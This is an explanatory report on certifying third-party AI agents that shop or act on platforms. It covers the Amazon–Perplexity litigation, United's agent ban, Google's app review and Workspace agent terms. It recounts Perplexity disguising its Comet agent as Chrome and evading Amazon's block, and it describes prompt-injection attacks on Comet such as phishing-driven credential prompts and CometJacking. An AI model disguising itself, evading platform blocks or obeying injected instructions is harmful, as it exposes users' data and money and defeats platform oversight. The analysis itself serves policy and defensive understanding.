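# Who should certify third-party AI agents that use digital platforms

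## What certifying a third-party agent means

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks, such as finding and buying a product. It differs from a chatbot, which only produces text. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, explains that an agent also acts on outside services and that its model picks the steps while the task is running. A third-party agent comes from a company other than the platform it uses, and acts for a user who has an account there. The platform may be a shop, a bank, an airline, a social network or any other online service where people hold accounts. Certification is a finding by a named body that an agent meets a published standard, and access to a platform may depend on that finding.

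Suppose a customer of a large online shop tells a shopping agent, made by another company, to reorder her usual coffee and spend no more than $20. The agent logs in to her account, searches, compares prices, fills the basket and pays with her stored card. The shop knows the customer but has never dealt with the company whose software is using her account.

Platforms have reacted very differently to such visits. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab confirmed that they block agents from customers' accounts, and Yelp admits only agents whose makers pay for its data, according to a Verge report relayed by Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Amazon turned away Muse, Meta's assistant, while Walmart and several other retailers agreed to let it shop.

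### How an agent gets in, and how a shop notices

An agent can reach the shop through an interface that the shop provides for software, usually called an API. The shop then defines which data and actions are available, how fast requests may come, how the software logs in and what its maker has to sign. An agent can also bypass this interface and operate an ordinary browser. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes a loop in which the model receives the page, as its underlying structure or an annotated screenshot, and outputs a command such as a click or a line of text, which automation software executes in the browser. The browser may run in the agent maker's data centre or on the user's own computer. If the user is already logged in to the shop in her own browser, the agent uses her existing session.

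The oldest way for a site to keep software out is robots.txt, a file that lists the automated visitors that should stay away from certain pages. Compliance is voluntary, and the site needs to know a visitor's name to list it. Manic (2026) reports in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Meta's Muse gave Amazon no name, so Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use instead. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a more detailed file in which a site states what agents may do. This would help with agents whose makers are willing to follow it, and the site could then concentrate on blocking the rest.

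Sites can try to keep bots out by filtering visitors by internet address, setting picture puzzles (CAPTCHAs), making the visitor's computer solve a small calculation, or comparing details of its browser and connection with those of known bots (fingerprinting). In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six agents to nine test sites with different defences. Some agents got past every defence. However, fingerprinting distinguished all six from human visitors and from one another, and features meant to hide an agent often made it easier to detect.

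Behaviour identifies agents more reliably than browser details do. Wang and colleagues ran seven agents 1,000 times each through mock flight booking, shopping and forum tasks, and had 56 students do the same tasks. Sorting the visitors by browser details alone scored 0.82 out of 1, while sorting them by typing, scrolling and mouse movements scored above 0.99. Several agents paste text or press keys a few milliseconds apart, which no human does. The commercial detection tool of Cloudflare, a security company whose services more than a fifth of websites use, detected one of the seven agents. These results apply to agents that made little effort to type like people, and their makers could change that.

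Even if a shop could perfectly detect when software was using its site, it would not know whether its customer had sent that software. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a scrambled user ID as a partial remedy. The ID lets a site act against one account behind an agent that many people share.

### Four questions about one visit

Certifying an agent means assessing whether it behaves safely and within what its user authorised. This is separate from identification (who the agent is), delegation (whether the user authorised it) and access (whether the platform must let it in). Much of the public argument about agents fails to distinguish these four questions.

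Identification is the narrowest form of certification. An agent's maker can sign each request with a cryptographic key, which is much harder to fake than a name. The signature ties the request to a company, but it doesn't show what the customer wants or how well the software works.

Delegation is the user's grant of authority to the agent. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) gives the fullest definition, in which the authority is revocable, identity-preserving, scope-limited and mode-specific. In the example, the user can withdraw the authority, and she remains the customer. The agent may do only what she has authorised, and only if her account permits it. The grant changes only how she uses the account, by software instead of by hand. Scope is the set of actions and data she has authorised the agent to handle, in this case coffee and $20.

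In practice, most agents that drive a browser skip this step and impersonate the user, so the shop's records show only her. South recommends a digital token that carries both her identity and the agent's. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) had proposed building such tokens on OAuth, the standard behind the screens where a user allows one app to use another. But ordinary OAuth suits agents badly, because it was designed for a person who is present to consent and a single step from one program to one server. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that developers who apply it to agents unchanged either replay the user's own token or issue a key that grants far too much access. Both practices make it impossible to establish later who did what.

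A well-made token can also stop an agent from passing on more authority than it received. But an instruction like "my usual coffee, under $20" must be translated into limits that a computer can enforce, and cryptography can't correct a mistake in that translation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that the choice of limits may itself depend on a model.

Certifying an agent concerns its conduct and follows the same steps as certifying a kettle. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describes these steps. A standard states the requirements. An assessor gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit, someone decides whether the evidence suffices, and the certifier issues a statement that the requirements are met. Later checks, called surveillance, keep the statement valid. The certifier may also be officially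 approved, which is called accreditation. Carnahan and Phelps warn that a standard covering a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element does not establish that the pot is electrically safe. A test of whether a shopping agent can complete a purchase would have the same defect if it did not cover what the agent does with the customer's order history.

Access is decided between the agent and the platform, so the user's permission is not enough to secure it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) argues that current laws and terms of service give platforms practically unlimited discretion to block agents. That discretion is the central issue in Amazon's lawsuit over the shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity.

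An agent can pass on one question and fail on another. A shop may recognise the agent's signature when the user withdrew her permission last week but an old token still works. The agent is then identified but no longer authorised. An agent she did authorise to buy coffee may also copy two years of her orders to its maker's servers, which no sensible standard would allow. Another may meet every requirement of an independent test and still be refused because the shop's terms forbid purchases by software. Walmart had agreed to admit Muse, but Walmart's routine bot checks stopped it anyway, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Engadget article. That article, Parvez's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (2026), lists mistaken detection, security and deliberate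 bans as reasons why agents fail to get in.

Pattison and colleagues disagree with Zhang and Xu about which answers should decide access. Pattison and colleagues consider identification and delegation nearly sufficient. They argue that a user entitled to a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an authenticated agent, and that the platform may restrict that agent only to address concrete harms, by the least restrictive means. Zhang and Xu add certification as a condition of access, so a platform may still exclude an agent that has not met the standard. The dispute is over whether the platform must prove that an agent does harm or the agent's maker must prove beforehand that it is safe.

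### Three designs for a certifier

Zhang and Xu distinguish three arrangements.

Under platform certification, each platform sets its own standard, tests agents against it and decides which to admit. An agent that works with ten platforms may therefore have to go through ten separate reviews.

Under government certification, a public authority sets the standard, examines the agent and issues the certificate. One certificate can then be valid on every platform the law covers.

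Under independent certification, an organisation that neither runs the platform nor makes the agent tests the agent against a published standard. A public authority supervises the procedure, for instance through rules on appeals and conflicts of interest, and leaves the testing to the organisation.

| Design | Who writes the standard | Who tests | Who pays | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
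| Platform | The platform | The platform or its contractor | The platform, perhaps with a fee from the agent's maker | The platform refuses both certificate and access |
| Government | Legislature or agency | The agency | Taxpayers, or the agent's maker through fees | The agency refuses the certificate; the platform refuses access where the law allows |
| Independent | A public authority, a standards body or the certifier | The certifier's auditors | Usually the agent's maker; a levy or public money could replace its fees | The certifier refuses the certificate; the platform refuses access where the rules allow |

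The roles in the table can be divided further. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, calls whoever develops and maintains a certification scheme the "scheme owner", and the owner need not be the body that runs it. For example, a government could write the standard for shopping agents without testing any agents itself.

The term "third party" can cause confusion here because the same vocabulary applies it to the assessment rather than the agent. A third-party assessment is one by a body that is independent of the product's provider and has no user interest in the product. ISO/IEC counts regulators who protect consumers as second parties because they represent users. Of the three designs, only independent certification is therefore third-party assessment in the strict sense, although the agent is a "third-party agent" under all of them. A consultant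 who works for the agent's maker and under its control performs a first-party assessment. The vocabulary also distinguishes independence, meaning freedom from another's control, from impartiality, meaning objectivity about the result, so a certifier could be independent without being impartial.

A certificate alone does not give an agent access to a platform under any of the designs. The platform keeps its full right to refuse an agent that the user has authorised, unless a law, a contract or the platform's own promise makes the certificate a limit on that right.

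### What a certificate can cover

Zhang and Xu list requirements that an assessor could verify. The table below arranges them under seven headings and adds, for each, a check that a tester might run on the shopping agent.

| Subject | Requirement in Zhang and Xu | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Data use | Read only what the task needs; limit storage and onward transfer | See whether the agent opens records unrelated to coffee |
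| Request rates | Respect limits on requests, parallel sessions and retries | Slow down a mock shop and count the retries |
| Scope | Verify the user's explicit authorisation; stay within it and within her account rights; disclose automation where it matters to others | Offer a cheaper price that requires a subscription |
| Logs | Record authorisations, actions, times, confirmations and errors | Reconstruct a disputed order from the log alone |
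| Revocation | Cancel credentials, stop pending actions and delete data as required when the user withdraws | Withdraw permission while an order is half complete |
| Incident response | Detect anomalies, suspend the agent and report; have procedures for stolen credentials and planted instructions | Hide an instruction to the agent in a product review |
| Liability | Accept responsibility for actions out of scope, misleading compliance claims and missing logs | Read the maker's contract with its users |

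Some of these are much harder to establish than others. A tester can measure request rates by counting requests. South considers revocation a largely unsolved problem once an agent has handed part of its task to other agents, because their tokens may keep working without any contact with the system that issued them. One precaution is to issue tokens that expire after a fixed number of uses. Liability is a commitment by the company that makes the agent, so a certificate that covers liability has to cover the company as well as the software. An agent can take different steps on different days in response to the same instruction, so a tester sees only a sample of its conduct. This is one reason to recertify agents, which means assessing them again when the certificate expires or the agent changes materially.

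### Reading, paying and sending a message

People need more assurance about an agent that moves money than about one that compares coffee prices. An agent allowed to compare listings should not automatically be allowed to pay. Zhang and Xu want the standard to become stricter when an agent goes from handling information to taking action, and stricter still when the action is irreversible, financially or legally significant, or harmful to others if it goes wrong.

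An agent that only reads pages needs relatively light certification because the user can usually discard a bad comparison with little harm. But a malicious page can contain hidden instructions that lead the agent to give away its user's data, an attack known as prompt injection. So the agent still needs some proof of how it handles data and hostile text.

Certifying an agent to make payments requires more, and how much more depends on the amount and type of payment. Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan's finance chief, said it is unsafe for agents to move money by using shared login details and reading the screen, and warned that customers who hand over their credentials may be liable for the consequences. InternetUA contrasts a mistaken grocery order, which is a nuisance, with an unauthorised transfer, which can do serious damage. Zhang and Xu would require separate user confirmation for high-risk actions,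 including irreversible transfers. Asking users to confirm every action would defeat the purpose, because people who see too many prompts start to approve them by reflex, which South calls consent fatigue.

An agent that sends messages may need strong proof even when no money is involved, because its messages affect people who never authorised it. The user cannot consent for the people whose words are in her inbox, or for friends who may assume that she wrote the messages they receive. A tester would therefore have to examine how the agent treats other people's data and whether it discloses that software wrote the message.

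A certificate can reflect this by naming the tasks it covers. The shopping agent might be certified to search and fill a basket but not to pay. The shop could then let it do everything up to payment, which the user would complete herself.

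## Amazon, Perplexity and United Airlines: the platform decides alone

Without certification, each platform decides which third-party agents to admit, and a judge reviews the decision only if someone sues. Amazon has spent nearly two years trying to keep Perplexity's shopping agent out of its store. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines banned all AI agents from buying its tickets.

### From a warning to an injunction

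In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) says the dispute began in November 2024 over a feature called "Buy with Pro". According to the letter, Perplexity placed its users' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it ran itself, which broke Amazon's Prime membership rules and could make it hard for buyers to return goods. Kaba writes that Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms.

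In early August 2025 Amazon noticed a new agent in its store. Perplexity had built an assistant into Comet, its web browser, and users could ask it to shop in their Amazon accounts. Comet presented itself to Amazon as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent openly, as its Conditions of Use require. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the block. Amazon complained again in September. On 31 October Kaba gave Perplexity three days to stop disguising Comet and to respect Amazon's decisions about agents.

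Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a company suing under the federal act must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information, causing at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

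On 9 March 2026 the district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order barring the agent from Amazon until trial. The judge found that Perplexity probably lacked authorisation because Amazon had refused it, regardless of what Amazon's customers had allowed. On this view, an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, put it on hold on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

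### The user is the one who enters

The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026. Its decision turned on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when Comet shops there.

The judges looked at how the assistant works. When a user asks it to find an item, software on her computer takes screenshots of the Amazon page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Her own browser carries out those instructions, so Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court took "access" to mean entering a computer system and read the statute's word "whoever" as referring to a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the central finding, that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The person who accesses Amazon is the user, and she has an account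 there.

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which the same court held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after a block and a cease-and-desist letter. Perplexity had received both. But Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine, and the judges found that difference decisive. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's theory could have made ordinary people who use agents criminally liable.

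Amazon also failed to show that it needed an injunction. Its evidence of harm was that the assistant might not pick the best price or product, which the court found comparatively weak and abstract. The court was also unconvinced by Amazon's security concerns. It wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

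The court only predicted who would probably win under two anti-hacking statutes, based on the evidence so far. Cooley points out that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. An agent that drives a browser in its maker's data centre is therefore at greater legal risk than one that runs on the user's laptop. This difference has little to do with safety, since either agent could be just as likely to mishandle the user's stored card.

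### What the ruling leaves to platforms

The decision does not require Amazon to serve an agent. In a footnote, the court said Amazon may still regulate access through the terms of service its users accept.

Amazon first petitioned on 18 August to have the ruling reversed, arguing that it had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents enter, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The Ninth Circuit rejected the petition on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Ten days later Amazon blocked Meta's Muse, and users who sent Muse to the store saw a popup saying that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something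 that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) states that both moves rely on contract law. News reports up to early December mention no ruling on the new complaint.

Relying on contract shifts some of the legal risk to customers, because they accepted the terms. Eric Goldman, a law professor, asks in a comment on McCarthy's analysis whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He sees a policy conflict. If every site can set up contractual barriers, people may incur serious liability by doing ordinary things online. But Amazon stated its wishes clearly, and site operators need some legal support against hostile visitors, even if they tend to claim too much.

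Other legal claims are available too, though some are hard to win. Pattison and colleagues discuss trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's goods. In 2000 eBay used it to stop a crawler that accounted for about 1.5% of its daily traffic. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, California's highest court rejected such a claim because the defendant's mass emails had neither damaged nor impaired Intel's servers. An agent placing one customer's coffee order is very unlikely to damage or impair a platform's servers either.

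A platform can block an agent by technical means without a court's permission. US competition law gives the agent's maker little help in challenging the block, because the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that companies have no general duty to aid their competitors. The maker can try to evade the block, as Perplexity did. Such evasion is less likely to count as hacking after the August ruling, so platforms and makers continue to compete over whether agents can be detected.

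### Amazon's security case and its commercial interests

Amazon has a serious security argument. Kaba cites Perplexity's own terms, which gave the company broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for data security. Kaba also cites press reports of successful attacks on Comet. In one test, the browser read an obvious phishing email, opened the malicious site and prompted its user to enter her bank login without warning her. In another, called CometJacking, a single click turned the assistant into a tool for stealing data. If a phishing email can fool an agent, a product listing might fool it too. Even if the user has consented to the agent's access, Amazon cannot watch Comet more closely or suspend it when researchers find a new flaw as long as it passes for Chrome.

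The letter's other complaint is that Comet degrades the shopping experience. It may miss the best price or delivery option, and it does not offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. This is a weaker argument, because a customer who dislikes her agent's choices can stop using it.

Amazon's decision to block outside agents is also hard to separate from its income. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertising (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon has its own shopping assistants, Alexa and Rufus, and a customer who sends an outside agent may never see the sponsored listings. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) places the Muse block in a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship. Amazon complains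 that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages, which could hurt the customer, Amazon's sales, or both.

Amazon and Meta disagree about how Muse handles customers' credentials. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store credentials. Meta had said at the launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", which stay in secure storage where the agent can use them without seeing them. An outside tester with access to Muse could find out who is right. For now, the public has only the companies' conflicting statements, and Amazon, which competes with Muse, decides whether to allow the agent on its site.

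Amazon also claims a right that goes beyond keeping out unsafe software. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said agents should operate openly and respect a service provider's decision "about whether or not to participate", as Constantin reports. Hendrickson compared agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's wishes. Under that principle, Amazon could refuse even an agent that identified itself and passed every test. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well. Either a strict security policy or self-preferencing could explain blocking all three companies' agents.

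### United bans purchases that the traveller approves

United put its ban in the contract that every passenger accepts by buying a ticket. The new Rule 6.J.6 prohibits using an AI agent to make, change or service a ticket, or to buy any other product or service, including seats and upgrades. The ban applies "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves" what the software does, according to the definition quoted in *United bans AI agents from buying its tickets, seats and upgrades* (Rijo, 2026). It also covers tools offered through travel agencies. Agents may still look up and display fares, according to two travel blogs that Rijo cites.

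United can cancel an AI agent's booking without notice. This rule appears next to the ban on hidden-city ticketing, in which a passenger buys a cheaper connecting flight and leaves at the connection. For breaches of its ticket rules, United reserves the right to charge the full value of the ticket, delete miles, end loyalty membership and ban the passenger permanently. The penalty clause's examples are all older practices, but its general wording also covers the rule on agents.

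United (2026) gave three reasons in its public statement and pointed to similar restrictions by banks and retailers. A certified agent could at least partly address each reason.

United warns that sharing login details with an outside assistant can expose sensitive information. An agent can avoid this if the airline issues it a limited, revocable token in place of the password, and a certifier can test how the agent stores what it receives. But only United can issue tokens for United accounts. If it declines, the agent's maker has to use the user's password or logged-in browser, and the danger remains. United's argument is even weaker for a travel agency's booking tool, which need not hold the traveller's United password.

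Agents may buy the wrong thing, change an account or spend miles by mistake. A standard could require the agent to show the flight, date and total price, then wait for the traveller's approval. Some mistakes would remain, because the summary could be wrong or the traveller could approve it without reading it. A certifier could measure how often that happens. However, United's rule also covers intended purchases, where the traveller has read everything and pressed the button herself.

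At check-in, a human must make a safety declaration that the bags contain no banned substances, such as explosives. A certificate can't qualify an agent to do this, because the agent hasn't seen inside the suitcase. But the agent can stop at that screen and hand over to the passenger, and a certificate could cover booking while excluding check-in. The safety declaration therefore supports a ban on agents making it, but doesn't explain why they aren't allowed to reserve seats.

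United calls the declaration an example, so it may have other aviation rules in mind. Like Amazon, it also has a commercial interest. The blog View from the Wing, one of Rijo's sources, reported that chief executive Scott Kirby does not want another middleman between the airline and its customers. United bars "unauthorized" agents in its statement, which might leave room for authorised ones, but it does not say how an agent could become authorised.

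### A test for a legitimate refusal

Pattison and colleagues propose three principles under which such refusals would need a justification.

The first is delegation: an authenticated agent exercises the user's entitlement rather than one of its own. One objection is that platforms may forbid customers to share an account with a friend. The reply is that the friend gets something he would otherwise have had to pay for, whereas the software would never have been a paying customer. This is persuasive about the software but less so about the company behind it, which may profit from the data or the customer relationship. Pattison and colleagues would treat collecting training data during a user's task as a breach of the agent's scope.

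The second principle, transparency, requires platforms to disclose what they block and why, and agents to identify themselves and show that a user has authorised them. Perplexity violated this principle when it presented Comet as Chrome. Amazon and United did announce their restrictions. But an agent's maker has little reason to identify its agent if the platform can use that information to block it, and a maker who expects to be blocked also has less reason to invest in safety.

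The third principle, proportional restriction, supplies the test. The platform needs evidence of a concrete risk from that class of agent, which may come from incidents and audits, or from safety tests that reveal a credible way for harm to occur. The restriction must then satisfy three conditions:

- it is suited to reducing the risk;
- no less restrictive measure would achieve the same;
- its costs do not outweigh its benefits.

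A platform can legitimately refuse an agent because of fraud, server load, safety or other people's privacy, but not to protect its competitive position or keep customers' data locked in.

Amazon's demand that Comet identify itself easily meets the conditions. The published attacks are evidence of a concrete risk, and identification helps Amazon manage it while placing little burden on an honest agent. Blocking Comet while Perplexity refused to comply also looks justified, since Perplexity had ruled out the milder measure and then evaded the first block. Once an agent identifies itself, Amazon could limit its request rate, or let it fill a basket and leave payment to the customer. A total ban would then fail the second condition unless Amazon could show that such limits do not work. The claimed right to refuse any agent, safe or not, fails at the start because it is not based on any risk.

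United's ban does worse. In its statement, United says what agents "can" or "may" do but cites no incident, audit or test. The known attacks on Comet could supply some of the missing evidence, but they concern one product, and the ban covers all agents. Tokens, confirmation screens and a human at check-in are all less restrictive than a ban. The ban also deprives travellers of a useful service. In the same statement, United praises its app for rescheduling flights in bad weather, and a traveller stuck in a meeting might want her agent to do that.

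Neither company has to pass this test under current US law. Pattison and colleagues offer it as a basis for new rules, and they accept that, without legislation, *Trinko* stands in the way of a right of access. Someone would also have to apply the test. A platform that judges its own restrictions will tend to find them necessary. It also often lacks the evidence to judge fairly, because it sees only what the agent does on its own site.

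Platforms also argue that because they own their infrastructure, they should be free to decide who uses it. Pattison and colleagues answer that the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which also stand between a site and its user. Hendrickson's restaurant comparison is open to a similar reply. A delivery app brings the restaurant into a business it never joined, but Muse's user already has an Amazon account and is trying to buy something there.

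### Server costs and lost advertising

Server cost is a legitimate ground for restricting agents under the test, and a platform can deal with it by capping requests or charging for them. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single question may generate 20 times the traffic of a human. But most automated AI traffic comes from scrapers that collect training data, which the three principles do not protect. At their peak in 2025, these scrapers produced as much as 32 times the traffic of agents acting for users on sites that Cloudflare serves. That figure predates Muse and the other assistants of 2026, so the agents' share has probably grown. Neither Amazon nor United emphasizes server cost. The costs in Kaba's letter are those of tracing and blocking Comet, and United's statement does not mention server load.

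The more difficult objection concerns advertising. An agent may never load the advertisements on a page, and if it does, no human sees them. If agents do most of the browsing, sites that depend on advertising lose their income. Pattison and colleagues reply that users may lawfully run ad blockers, and that an agent has the same effect. They add that large platforms have been accused of taking publishers' content and the revenue from it. They expect new sources of income to develop, such as licences and small payments that agents negotiate page by page.

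The ad-blocker comparison proves less than Pattison and colleagues want. A user may block advertisements, but a site may also turn away visitors who do, so her freedom to block them does not oblige the site to serve her. Pattison and colleagues also say only that advertising revenue "may" turn out to be an illegitimate ground for restrictions, and they would allow cost-based restrictions if independent publishers were losing income faster than new payment schemes could replace it.

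That exception suits a newspaper much better than it suits Amazon or United. A newspaper may earn nothing from the visit when an agent summarises its article. When an agent buys coffee or a flight, the shop or airline still makes the sale. It loses the chance to show the customer something else on the way, but it could charge the agent's maker a fee for that loss without keeping the agent out.

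## Google, Cloudflare and Visa: checks run by platforms and networks

Amazon and United refuse outside agents without offering them a test to pass, but some other companies do offer one. Google reviews outside apps before they may read its users' email, Cloudflare lists bots and agents whose operators it has identified, and Visa approves agents that shop with its cards. Google checks apps for its own platform, while Cloudflare and Visa run networks between agents and websites, so they can check an agent once on behalf of many shops.

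### Google's review of apps that read Gmail

Google's review covers any outside app that requests data from a Google account. Google set it up before AI agents were common. The app must ask for specific permissions, which Google calls scopes and divides into three groups. The examples below come from Nango, which sells software for connecting apps, and most of the durations come from Google's help pages.

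| Permission | Examples | What Google requires | Expected duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitive | The user's email address; Drive files she opens with the app | At most a check of the app's name, logo and website | 2–3 business days |
| Sensitive | Sending Gmail; most of Calendar | A review of the app's purpose and its use of data | 10 business days |
| Restricted | Reading Gmail; most of Drive and Chat | A stricter review, plus a security assessment if the app can reach the data through a server | Up to several weeks |

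The strictest group contains the permissions that expose the most data. Reading a user's inbox therefore gets more scrutiny than sending mail in her name, even though an agent that sends bad mail can harm people who never authorised it.

Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires the developer to prove ownership of the app's website and publish a privacy policy that explains how the app uses the data. Google accepts only certain types of app, so the developer selects the app's type and explains why narrower permissions would not be enough. The developer also submits a video that shows a user granting access and what the app does with each permission. For software that automates tasks, the video must also show how a user sets up a chain of actions and where the data go. Google's Trust & Safety team reviews the application and emails any questions.

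If the app can reach restricted data through a server, the developer must also hire a Google-approved security laboratory, which applies a framework called CASA (Cloud Application Security Assessment). According to Google's *Security Assessment*, CASA's requirements come from a standard by OWASP, a software security non-profit. Apps with more users or wider permissions go into higher tiers, and an app that has passed at tier 3 stays in that tier in later years. Developers that already hold security certificates face fewer checks. An app that passes receives a letter confirming that it can handle data securely and delete user data on request.

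Under Google's *Annual Recertification*, the letter is valid for 12 months from its effective date, after which the app must pass another assessment to keep its access. Adding a restricted permission before then can also trigger a new assessment.

When Google introduced the assessment in 2019, developers faced a bill of $15,000 to $75,000 or more, according to GMass' *My feelings on Google's $15,000-$75,000 OAuth verification process and security assessment*. Nylas' *Express Google OAuth Security Review*, an advertisement for help with the process, gives the same range. Inbox Dog, a small developer, more recently put the cost at about $550 a year. Approval took two to three weeks, mostly spent waiting for Google. A cost of $550 a year is unlikely to keep a start-up out of Gmail, though the old price could have.

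Preparing for the assessment also exposed defects in Inbox Dog's software, which put no limit on how often someone could request access keys and had no function for deleting them. The assessment therefore improves security practice, but it provides much less evidence about an agent's conduct. An app could protect its servers well and still contain a model that obeys an instruction hidden in an email.

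A developer who disagrees with the outcome has to take it up with Google. The instructions for restricted permissions describe correspondence with Trust & Safety but no appeal to an outside body. EU regulators have issued orders to Google, but those are separate from this process. An outside laboratory does the testing, but Google chooses the framework, approves the laboratory and decides whether to grant access. Google could also benefit from refusing access, because an assistant that reads and answers Gmail competes with its own assistant, Gemini.

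### New terms for agents in Gmail and Drive

Google is about to treat agents differently from other apps. According to its *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026), on 24 November 2026 Google released a set of servers that let agents use Gmail, Drive, Calendar and other Workspace services. The servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools. Each server offers agents ready-made actions, such as searching mail or creating a draft.

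From 1 February 2027, AI agents will have to use Google's Workspace MCP servers or, according to TrustList's *Google Workspace will make AI agents use its MCP servers*, its new command-line tool. The new clause covers any tool that "is or is driven by an AI Agent", as well as services that use an AI model (Smith, 2026, *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*). Developers declare whether their software is an agent, and the terms forbid disguising one. Ordinary apps can keep using the older interface. The clause probably covers even a hobbyist's script that sends her own email to an AI model, although Google exempts such personal projects from its app review.

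Google gives a safety reason for the change. It designed the older interface for apps that worked at a human pace, where a valid login token implied that the user wanted the action. An agent with the same token can do many things the user never intended. TrustList reports that the new tools therefore make a person confirm before an agent sends email, changes who can open a Drive file or makes bulk edits. Drafting and summarising need no confirmation, which limits the number of prompts and so reduces consent fatigue. The confirmation step checks an agent's conduct at the moment it acts, which a yearly laboratory assessment can't do.

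The terms allow an agent's maker to process the data only for tasks the user has authorised. The maker may not train models on the data and must delete them when the user disconnects the agent. It may keep material derived from the data, such as a searchable index of her mail, for only 30 days. Smith points out that an assistant which answers questions about last year's contracts would have to rebuild its index every month. The privacy gain justifies this burden if Google's own assistant, Gemini, is under the same limit. If Gemini may keep such an index for longer, the limit is self-preferencing.

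Smith and TrustList both report that makers may not use Workspace data to build a rival service, a restriction that is hard to defend on safety grounds. Smith describes the banned product as "competing" and TrustList describes it as "similar". TrustList's wording would be much broader, because an email assistant with its own inbox screen is similar to Gmail whether or not it takes any customers from Google. The ban on training already protects users from having their emails used to train someone's model, so this additional ban mainly protects Google.

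Google also gives some agent makers more access than others. Its public Gmail server can create drafts but can't edit or send them. Google's documentation reserves those functions for partners, according to Smith, and Google hasn't explained who qualifies. Anthropic advertises that its assistant Claude can send, answer and forward Gmail messages. A small developer whose user has granted the same permissions can only create drafts, and from February will breach the terms by going back to the older interface. Google may have a good reason to start with a few large partners, since mistakes in sending mail are hard to undo, but a published test would let small developers qualify too.

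Heavy users will also have to pay. In May, Google (2026) expected fewer than 1% of active developers to exceed the standard limits. From 1 April 2027, it will slow down projects that exceed the free limits without joining the paid tier, according to its documentation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google Puts a Toll Gate on AI Agents*, puts the price at $0.10 to $0.50 per 1,000 requests and sees the change as an opening bid in a negotiation over who gets paid. A fee is still a milder response to the cost of agents than Amazon's block, provided that Google charges rivals no more than it has to.

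A week before announcing these terms, Google published a guide for websites that want to admit its own agent, summarised in *Google lists six ways sites still block its AI agent* (Rijo, 2026). Google advises sites to identify Google-Agent by its name, a published list of internet addresses and, for some requests, a signature, and then to exempt it from CAPTCHAs and per-address limits. The agent can fill baskets and make bookings, and it generally ignores robots.txt. Google asks much more of agents that enter Workspace than it wants other sites to ask of its own agent. An inbox is more sensitive than most shop pages, which justifies part of the difference.

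### Cloudflare's list and the signature behind it

The signature on some of Google-Agent's requests belongs to a method called Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025. It works in three steps:

1. The operator creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other.
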